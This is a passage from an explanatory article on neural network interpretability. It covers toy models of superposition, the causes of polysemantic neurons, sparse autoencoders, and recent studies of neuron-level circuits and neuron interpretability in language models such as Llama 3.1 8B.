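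A version without the ReLU stored only the m most important concepts, no matter how rare they were. Without the ReLU, a reading of -0.5 for an absent concept is as large an error as a reading of 0.5. The ReLU changes the negative reading to 0, the correct value, so a negative overlap causes no error as long as only one concept is present.

The offset b can remove small positive readings too. In the pentagon, a concept at strength 1 gives readings of about 0.31 for its two neighbours and -0.81 for the other two. If the network lengthens every direction to about 1.2 and sets every offset to -0.45, the neighbours' readings fall to 0 and the concept's own reading stays at 1. But a concept at strength 0.5 then gives a reading of only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found a milder version of this compromise in trained networks, with slightly negative offsets and slightly longer directions.

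### Three concepts at 120 degrees

Two neurons can represent three concepts, but the concepts' directions must overlap. For example, dog could be (1, 0), grass (-0.5, 0.87) and snow (-0.5, -0.87). Each pair of directions is 120 degrees apart and has a dot product of -0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The total squared overlap across the six ordered pairs is 1.5, the lowest possible for three unit vectors in two dimensions.

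A dog alone at strength 1 gives readings of 1 for dog, -0.5 for grass and -0.5 for snow. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which match the original strengths exactly. The same is true for any concept that appears alone, at any strength.

When a dog and grass are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and -1. ReLU changes these to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network detects the right two concepts but at half their strength. With the dog at strength 1 and the grass at 0.4, the readings are 0.8, -0.1 and -0.7. ReLU then sets the grass reading to 0, so the network misses the grass.

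The activations still contain the right answer in both cases. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 1 and 0 in the first case and 1, 0.4 and 0 in the second. This works whenever at least one concept is absent. But if all three are present at the same strength, their directions add up to (0, 0) and, as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish the input from an empty one.

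So superposition reduces the error only if concepts rarely occur together. Suppose that the three concepts are equally important, occur independently with probability p, and always have strength 1 when present. Storing two of them orthogonally and guessing the average for the third gives an expected squared error of p(1 - p). With the 120-degree arrangement and no offsets, the squared error is 0.5 when two concepts are present and 3 when all three are, so the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

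| Probability p of each concept | Error when the third concept is dropped | Error with all three at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Below p = 1/3 the overlapping arrangement is better, by a factor of more than 60 for very rare concepts. A trained network can also adjust its offsets and the lengths of its directions, so it may switch at a different point. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches when they varied how rare the concepts were and how much one of them mattered. Depending on both, the network dropped that concept, stored it with overlap, or gave it its own dimension. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment with other activation functions, the boundaries between these outcomes looked quite different.

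### Two concepts in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two concepts and one neuron. A dog adds 1 to the neuron's activation h and grass subtracts 1, so h = f_1 - f_2, where f_1 and f_2 are the strengths of dog and grass. The decoder estimates f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(-h). If each strength is either 0 or 1, both estimates are correct unless dog and grass occur together, in which case h is 0 and so are both estimates.

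If the concepts occur independently with probability p, the share of each concept's variance that this decoder recovers is

R² = 1 - p/(1 - p).

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, so one dimension can carry two rare concepts almost perfectly.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, recovers at most half of the variance, however rare the concepts are. For rare concepts, the best linear decoder for "dog" outputs about half the correct value when a dog is present, and about minus half when grass is present, though the correct value is then zero. It can't do better because a straight line that rises when h goes from 0 to 1 must fall when h goes from 0 to -1. A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't prove that a layer lacks a concept, since a ReLU might recover it almost perfectly.

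Opposite directions aren't always the best way to store two concepts in one dimension. In a comment published by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the expected loss exactly for this case, without offsets. He found that when both concepts are common and important, the best solution can give them nearly the same weight, about 0.71. The network then stores roughly their sum and can't tell them apart.

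### Which neurons become polysemantic

In the 120-degree example, the first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to grass and snow. Rotating the directions changes these responses, but each neuron always responds to at least two concepts. A neuron does not respond to a concept only when the concept's direction is at right angles to the neuron's axis, and at most one of the three directions can be.

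The basic toy model can't show whether training favours particular neurons. It applies no nonlinear function to h, so every rotation of h gives the same output. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer, which gives it a privileged basis, and trained the network on ten concepts with five neurons. They kept the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting.

| How often each concept is present | What the five neurons store |
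|---|---|
| 50% or more | One concept each |
| 20% to 50% | Three store one concept each, and two share three concepts |
| 15% | Two store one concept each, and three share five |
| 12% | One stores one concept, and four share six |
| 5% to 8% | All five share eight concepts |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten concepts has its own pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, so each concept in the last row can have its own pair. Each neuron belongs to four pairs, so it responds to four concepts. If each concept activates its two neurons equally, it is 60 degrees from every concept it shares a neuron with and at right angles to the rest.

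This network does not need its middle ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues gave the middle layer offsets, training made them positive, so the ReLU changed nothing. They therefore changed the task to outputting the absolute value of every strength, which needs the nonlinearity, and let strengths range from -1 to 1. Two neurons can do this for a concept of strength f, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(-f).

With 100 concepts and 40 neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when concepts were present at least 30% of the time. At 10% a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At frequencies between these extremes, the neurons that stored the most important concepts tended to remain monosemantic, while others in the same layer stored many concepts of lower importance. Many neurons had a large weight for one concept and small weights for others. As in the earlier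 calculation with cats and cars, the examples that activate such a neuron most strongly would make it look monosemantic.

Which concepts share a neuron also depends on which ones occur together. In the basic toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained, concepts that always appeared together tended to lie at right angles, while concepts that never did tended to point in opposite directions. They also trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten concepts, where the concepts in each set always appeared together. Concepts within a set were nearly orthogonal to each other but overlapped with those in the other set. A layer can therefore look free of superposition when tested on one kind of photograph, even though it stores more concepts than it has neurons. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts fits this pattern, because a photograph rarely shows both close up.

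But when the network didn't have enough room to put correlated concepts at right angles, it placed them side by side, or merged two of them into one direction that stored their sum.

### Almost at right angles

Extra concepts cause large overlaps in two dimensions, but the overlaps can be much smaller in a wide layer, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

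For two random directions of length 1 in a layer of m neurons, the probability that their dot product lies outside the range from -ε to ε is at most 2e^(-mε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is less than e^(mε²/4), some set of N directions has every pair's dot product within this range. Setting ε = 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. With 10,000 neurons, the formula then guarantees room for about 70 billion directions. With 1,000 neurons it guarantees only 12, although 1,000 exactly orthogonal directions fit. Allowing directions to overlap slightly therefore adds a huge amount of room only if the layer is wide enough for the amount of overlap allowed.

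The overlaps still add up when many concepts are present at once. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.01. If 100 other concepts are present at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical interference is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. With 10,000 other concepts present, the interference is about 1, as large as the reading for a concept at strength 1. The layer can store billions of concepts in this sense, but only a small fraction of them can be present together.

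The number of neurons a layer needs also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues compare two results for inputs with at most k concepts present. If one fixed linear map must read every combination to within a set error, the number of neurons must grow almost as fast as k². If the decoder instead searches for a small set of concepts that would explain h, the number grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor, provided the directions are suitable. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the number of neurons in the first case and doubles it in the second. A network's next layer can't run such a search, because it computes only weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function. Researchers can run one on stored activations, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do something similar.

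Interference may also make a network easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues looked for the small changes to the toy model's input that would most damage its output. The model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of concepts stored per dimension. They hesitated to conclude that superposition causes the same weakness in real networks.

### Three causes of polysemantic neurons

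Superposition forces some neurons to respond to several concepts, but a neuron can do so without superposition. This happens when concepts have orthogonal directions that don't line up with the axes, as in the two-neuron rotation example. Elhage and colleagues also acknowledge that every neuron can help to represent every input in a code with no superposition.

Chance is a third cause. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every concept, which is called incidental polysemanticity. The paper's toy network resembles Elhage and colleagues', but it receives one concept at a time and has a penalty λ on the size of each weight. Training raises each weight of concept i in proportion to (1 - |w_i|²) times the weight, where |w_i| is the length of the concept's direction. The penalty lowers every weight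 by the same amount. If |w_i|² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.2 gains 0.02 from training and loses 0.01 to the penalty, so it grows. A weight of 0.05 gains only 0.005 and loses 0.01, so it shrinks. Eventually only one large weight survives, usually the one that was largest at the start.

Two concepts may by chance have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. If both weights have the same sign, the concepts interfere and training pushes one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the negative reading and training does not separate them. There are about d²/2 pairs of concepts, each pair starts on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about d²/(4m). For 256 concepts, this is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues' experiments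 roughly matched this formula over that range.

The experiment assumes that concepts never occur together. If two concepts on the same neuron sometimes did, the network would make errors, and training would tend to separate them. The experiment shows that chance can produce polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't show how many of the polysemantic neurons in a trained image classifier or language model arose this way. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

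The three causes make different predictions:

| Observation | Rotated orthogonal directions | Superposition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products between concepts | All zero | Many not zero | Zero except for a few pairs |
| Number of concepts stored | At most m | More than m | At most m |
| Can a rotation give each concept its own neuron? | Yes | No | No |
| After training again from new random weights | Different mixtures | Concepts that rarely occur together tend to share again | Different pairs share |

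The count in the second row distinguishes superposition from rotation and chance, and the dot products then distinguish rotation from chance. Adding neurons is another test, because sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should disappear once there are enough of them, whereas accidental sharing declines only in proportion to 1/m.

Under some definitions, the accidental pairs also count as superposition. Shi and colleagues require that each concept's direction overlap with at least one other concept's, and that a single decoder recover every concept to a stated accuracy. Two concepts in opposite directions along one neuron's axis meet both conditions, even if thousands of other neurons are unused. Shi and colleagues therefore treat recovering more than m concepts as a separate and stronger claim.

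A list of labels for a polysemantic neuron gives neither the angles nor the count, and the labels may not name different concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) studied neurons that respond to a word such as "bank" in both of its senses. A researcher who labels such a neuron "finance" and "rivers" would call it polysemantic, but it may just detect the word.

They tested this on 407 words with several meanings, in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each word, they compared the neurons' activations in pairs of sentences. In all nine models, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings (average cosine similarity 0.117 in the largest model) than for different words with the same meaning (0.076). In a related test, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron contained the same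 word. That figure applies only to words with several meanings, because the data included no others.

Even so, correcting for shared words reclassified only 10.4% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2, averaged over layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained. They also argue that the similarity isn't merely left over from the model's input, where both senses of a word have the same embedding, but their numbers only weakly support this. Their measure of how much the word form matters was 0.71 to 0.88 for the embeddings, and it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through GPT-2's layers.

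### From the toy model to trained networks

Other researchers have reproduced the main toy results. Besides Redwood Research and McGrath, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI repeated several of the experiments. The model is also still useful for testing new methods because the correct answer is known. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to check whether a method for splitting a network's weights into parts finds the correct parts. These results do not show that large networks store concepts in the same way.

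Elhage and colleagues' best evidence that real networks resemble the toy model is that it predicts several things already observed in trained networks. Its layers often contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as real ones do. It also predicts more polysemantic neurons where concepts are rarer. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows in later layers, which detect more specific and therefore rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But this evidence is indirect, since rotation or chance could also produce a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways besides having rarer concepts.

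The counting argument carries over from the toy network more easily than the geometry does. If a layer stores more than m concepts, each as a direction, some of the directions must overlap, however the network was trained. Language models plausibly have more concepts than neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, themselves included, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens (words or parts of words). Superposition also causes the least error for rare concepts like these. However, a model could represent a person as a combination of more general concepts, as CLIP seems to do for most people, so it could store information about a million people without needing a million directions.

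A direct test would require one decoder to recover more than m concepts from a layer with m neurons, where the concepts can vary separately and every one is recovered accurately. The 660 classifiers that Doumanoglou and colleagues trained on layers of 512 units don't meet this requirement, because their concepts included parts as well as whole objects, and these don't vary independently. If "muzzle" is present whenever "dog" is, a layer may need only one direction for both. Researchers must also estimate the directions, whereas in the toy model they can read them from W.

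The exact shapes are the result least likely to generalise. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the pentagons and other regular figures are at least partly peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues that uses a quadratic loss instead of a ReLU, and it tends to put many concepts into one large overlapping block rather than several small figures. The conditions for overlap also differ. In that model, sharing a dimension can help only if a concept's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare extreme values, is above 3. A concept that is either absent or present at strength 1 must therefore be present less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%, whereas the switch in the three-concept calculation above came at 33%.

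Trained networks may also contain concepts that don't fit the toy model. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. For these, d isn't simply a count of directions, so comparing it with the number of neurons doesn't show whether the layer has run out of room.

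## Neurons and learned directions in language models

Unlike the toy network, a language model has no known list of concepts. Researchers either describe the neurons one by one or learn a set of candidate directions from the activations, and they disagree about which works better.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone.

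The MLP block multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The result is h, and its entries are the neurons. A second matrix, the down-projection, maps h back to the length of the residual stream. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Its MLP blocks also multiply each neuron's activation by a second weighted sum, so a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units because they can respond to different things.

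If v_k is column k of the down-projection, the block's output is

h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + ... + h_m v_m.

Each neuron adds its own direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The neurons' axes are orthogonal in h, but their 14,336 output directions can't all be orthogonal in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concept directions without using any labels. It calculates a strength for each of N candidate directions, then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

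f_i = ReLU(r_i·h + c_i), and h' = b + f_1 w_1 + ... + f_N w_N.

The vector r_i reads feature i from the activations, and w_i, which has length 1, is the feature's direction. N is usually larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts all these vectors and offsets to minimise the average of

|h - h'|² + λ(f_1 + ... + f_N).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths and pushes most of them to zero.

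With this penalty, an SAE can find the right directions even when they don't lie on the neurons' axes. In the two-neuron code from earlier, a dog alone at strength 1 gives the activations (0.8, 0.6). Rebuilding them from the two axes takes strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, for a penalty of 1.4λ. Rebuilding them from the dog direction takes only a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. The reduction is the same for grass alone, so if the concepts usually appear separately, the SAE gets the lowest penalty by learning their actual directions.

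If two concepts often appear together, the sparsity penalty can favour a combined direction over the two separate ones. A dog and grass, both at strength 1, add up to (0.2, 1.4), a vector of length 1.41. The penalty is 2λ with two separate directions, but only 1.41λ with a single "dog on grass" direction. An SAE with room in its dictionary may therefore learn the combination as an extra feature, even though the network stores two orthogonal concepts.

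### A transformer with 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and mostly studied one with 4,096. They preferred an SAE to more powerful search algorithms partly because those algorithms might recover concepts from h that the network itself couldn't access.

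One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One of the researchers rated a range of neurons and learned features without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

No neuron matches the learned feature that responds to Arabic script, so this layer seems to represent the script with a direction rather than a single neuron. The feature's direction has entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value for 27 neurons. The neuron that follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

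The ratings favour the SAE a little because its training makes each feature rarely active, and something that responds to one token in a thousand is easier to describe than something that responds to one in ten. The model was also tiny, with only 512 neurons, so concepts almost inevitably shared them. Neurons in a larger model might get better ratings.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train networks with cleaner neurons, even letting only one neuron be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, that never occur together. Each calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three the rest of the time. The average loss, which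 is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, is 0.75 × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, even though no two directions have to overlap. Rotation, superposition and chance therefore aren't the only causes of polysemantic neurons.

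Larger models seem to contain both neurons dedicated to one feature and neurons that respond to many unrelated ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to detect features using only k neurons, and varied k. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some features had what looked like dedicated neurons, such as one for French text. In the early layers, detecting a phrase like "social security" typically required several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases.

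A combination of such neurons can be very precise. Suppose three neurons all respond to a phrase, and each also responds to 2% of other text. If those responses are independent, all three are active together on only 0.0008% of other text. A later layer can use the combination to detect the phrase, even though none of the three would be much use alone.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

By 2025, many researchers assumed that neurons were the wrong units for studying language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons.

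They looked for circuits, which here means small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give a higher score to "are" than to "is". Some sentences contain a distracting noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" and not "do". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and calculated

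faithfulness = (m(C) - m(none)) / (m(all) - m(none)),

where "none" means that every unit is at its average and "all" is the unchanged model. If the unchanged model gives a difference of 4, the fully averaged one gives 0 and the circuit gives 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and the rest of the model without it scores 0. They chose the units from 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

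The result depended heavily on which units Arora and colleagues used. Earlier work had compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP block's output, after the down-projection. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection, which are the neurons as defined above. Circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a privileged basis, while nothing similar happens to the outputs. The down-projection also spreads each neuron's contribution across many outputs. If v_k points in a random direction, it takes about 1,800 of its 4,096 entries to account for 90% of its squared length. A circuit made of outputs may therefore need well over a thousand of them to preserve the effect of one neuron.

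Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the researchers changed how they chose the units. They had been using integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's importance by moving its activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the paired sentence. At each step, the method calculates how much a small further change would affect m. These estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

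The replacement, called RelP, treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number for the input at hand. Llama's nonlinear function is x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP holds the 0.88 fixed, so the credit it assigns to x, 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, equals the output. Multiplying x by the ordinary gradient would give 2.18. Where the network multiplies two quantities a and b, crediting each with its value times its gradient would count the product ab twice, so RelP halves each credit. These rules affect only which units are chosen, and the researchers tested the circuits on the original model.

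With RelP, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, about as well as SAE features. That is at most about 0.04% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers chose units without paired sentences, neurons also needed much smaller circuits than the other units. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

The connections are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

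### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The same researchers then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for importance. A language model had written short descriptions of these neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, which they called "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

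They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between -4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes were as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. Changing that neuron's activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

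That neuron clearly matters to the model's behaviour, which is the fourth of the claims that "this network has a dog neuron" can include. But three other neurons belong to the same group. The Dallas group has two neurons, one of which mainly responds to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is a Dallas neuron. The model may identify the city from a combination of neurons, as CLIP does with most of the people it recognises. The 23 neurons make up only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense, so the other 234 could be much harder to interpret.

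### Sparse does not mean single

A code can use few neurons without giving each concept its own neuron. Two hundred neurons is a small number for subject-verb agreement, but a single-neuron code would have one neuron that responds only to plural subjects.

The count of 200 neurons doesn't rule out such a code, because they can be spread across 32 layers, an average of about six per layer. Some may identify the subject while others affect the choice of verb. A circuit can also be small without its neurons being monosemantic. In the two-neuron code for dogs and grass, the circuit for dogs has only two neurons, and both also respond to grass.

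The result is evidence against a code with randomly oriented directions. If the model stored grammatical number along a random direction in one MLP layer, it would take about 6,400 of the layer's 14,336 neurons to account for 90% of the direction's squared length. The behaviour might survive with less than 90% of it, but 200 neurons across the whole model is still far more concentrated. However, a model needs subject-verb agreement all the time, and in the toy network, important and common concepts were most likely to have neurons to themselves. Rarer concepts might therefore need larger circuits or share more neurons.

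### Different neurons for different examples

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons each time it does a task, and whether it also uses them for other tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units that mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as all units selected in at least half of the examples.

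The researchers did this with individual neurons and with whole components (attention heads and entire MLP blocks). They ranked units using two methods, RelP and a version of integrated gradients. In the table, reuse is the share of a typical example's units that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

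| Units and ranking method | Reuse within a task | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Neuron circuits are therefore much more specific than component circuits, but most of the neurons that matter in one example don't matter in most others. The one exception to the specificity result was a task that involves identifying who receives an object in a sentence, where removing the task's own neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

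The two studies used neuron sets of very different sizes, which may explain why reuse was low even though 200 neurons are enough for subject-verb agreement. Li and Subramani's models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% is at least 22,900. Many of those probably have small effects, and their ranking could easily change from one example to the next. Reuse was also low when Li and Subramani took only the top 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons. Subject-verb agreement is also a more uniform task, since every sentence follows one of a few templates and requires the same distinction.

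A task can also involve different concepts in different examples. The sums 23 + 45 and 61 + 18 contain different numbers, so even a network with one neuron for every number would use partly different neurons for them. Low reuse of neurons across examples therefore doesn't show that individual concepts lack their own neurons, but it does mean that one can't treat the neurons found in a few examples as the neurons for addition.

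The list also depends on the ranking method. For the same task, the two methods found neuron-level circuits with an average overlap of only 0.16, calculated like IoU. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 28% of their neurons.

### Do learned features do better?

In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of SAE features were only slightly more consistent than circuits made of neurons, and about equally specific. The gap in accuracy was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. If neurons were simply the wrong units, SAE features should have improved consistency more.

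SAE features also have faults. A feature for a broad concept may split into several narrower ones when the dictionary grows. Another fault, called absorption, results from the sparsity penalty. For example, if a model has orthogonal directions for "starts with S" and the word "short", the word activates both. If each has a strength of 1, representing them separately gives a penalty of 2λ. An SAE can reduce this to 1.41λ by learning one direction that combines them and leaving the "starts with S" feature at zero for this word. Someone who looked only at that feature's strongest examples would conclude that it detects words starting with S, and would miss that it doesn't activate on "short".

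An SAE also never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Arora and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer neurons, since whatever part of a computation the SAE fails to reproduce goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. In their own comparison, they let SAE circuits include this error as an extra unit.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. A language model then described each feature and predicted from the description where the feature would be active. By this measure, features from random transformers were about as interpretable as those from trained ones.

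An SAE can find interpretable features in a random transformer because the text itself has structure. Each token enters the transformer as a distinct vector, and the random layers preserve some of the differences between these vectors, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept. La Rosa and colleagues had used untrained image classifiers as a control for the same reason.

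The objection is weaker against evidence about how features affect the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns only from activations, so a feature's effect on the output is an independent check. A feature for Arabic script passes this check if it makes Arabic tokens more likely. A random transformer's predictions have no sensible relation to the text, so its features should pass only by luck.

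The evidence doesn't show that SAE features are generally better than neurons. In the one-layer model, SAE features were clearly easier to describe, and the Arabic feature had no equivalent neuron. But in larger models, circuits made of neurons can be as small and specific as those made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of learned feature with MLP neurons, which seems like a minimum standard.

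### "Already clean"

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. The essay appeared on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

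He now thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects V-shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

These extra cases make the new description, "V-shape", more convincing than a word chosen afterwards to cover two known examples. We can use it to predict which other images should activate the neuron and which shouldn't. However, the images that Olah and colleagues optimised for this neuron contained details such as whiskers and shiny metal, which wouldn't be needed to activate a pure V-shape detector.

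Cammarata's theory of recursive generalisation holds that a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another example of a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also responded to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

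In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates about 90% of the poles respond mainly to one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related roles, and he can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, he and others at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of them. After studying a random sample of 500 neurons with newer AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of the sample have one main meaning.

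Sampling error adds only about 4 percentage points of uncertainty to the 70%. The definition of "one main meaning" matters far more. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought the definition was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz warns against reading the numbers as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since they come from different models and tests. Even Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful response, acknowledges that Cammarata may well be wrong. When these replies appeared, a more detailed technical paper was still to come.

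Nanda's objection is a good one. Cammarata proposes counting a neuron's two or three meanings as a single group, because he thinks the network treats them as similar. That may be the right way to understand a network, but a neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" doesn't meet the strict standard of responding to only one concept. The audit also concerns a neuron's main function. Many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy network would pass such a test, because one weight was much larger than the rest, even though the network used superposition. A percentage like 90% would also be more informative alongside the score for random directions in the same layers, because in BERT random directions looked meaningful about as often as neurons did.

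Even if every neuron encoded exactly one of the network's own concepts, human concepts could still be spread over many neurons, as with the coloured shapes. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. A model with neurons that specific would need many of them to cover "satisfaction" or "money". He similarly expects deception to consist of smaller building blocks.

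Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron with a harmless meaning could play a part in something quite different when it is active together with another neuron. Describing each neuron separately wouldn't reveal that.

### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train a model so its neurons are easier to understand. Bricken and colleagues tried to do this by limiting how many neurons could be active, but abandoned that method. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead limited the connections by forcing most of the model's weights to be exactly zero.

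A limit on connections can favour aligning concepts with single neurons, even where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate. Rotating a layer doesn't change the usual penalty on squared weights, but it can change the number of non-zero weights. A later neuron needs only one connection to read a concept that lies on one neuron's axis, whereas reading a concept along a direction that runs across 50 neurons takes 50 connections.

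The resulting circuits can be very small. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers involved, says that half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour. A well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP blocks.

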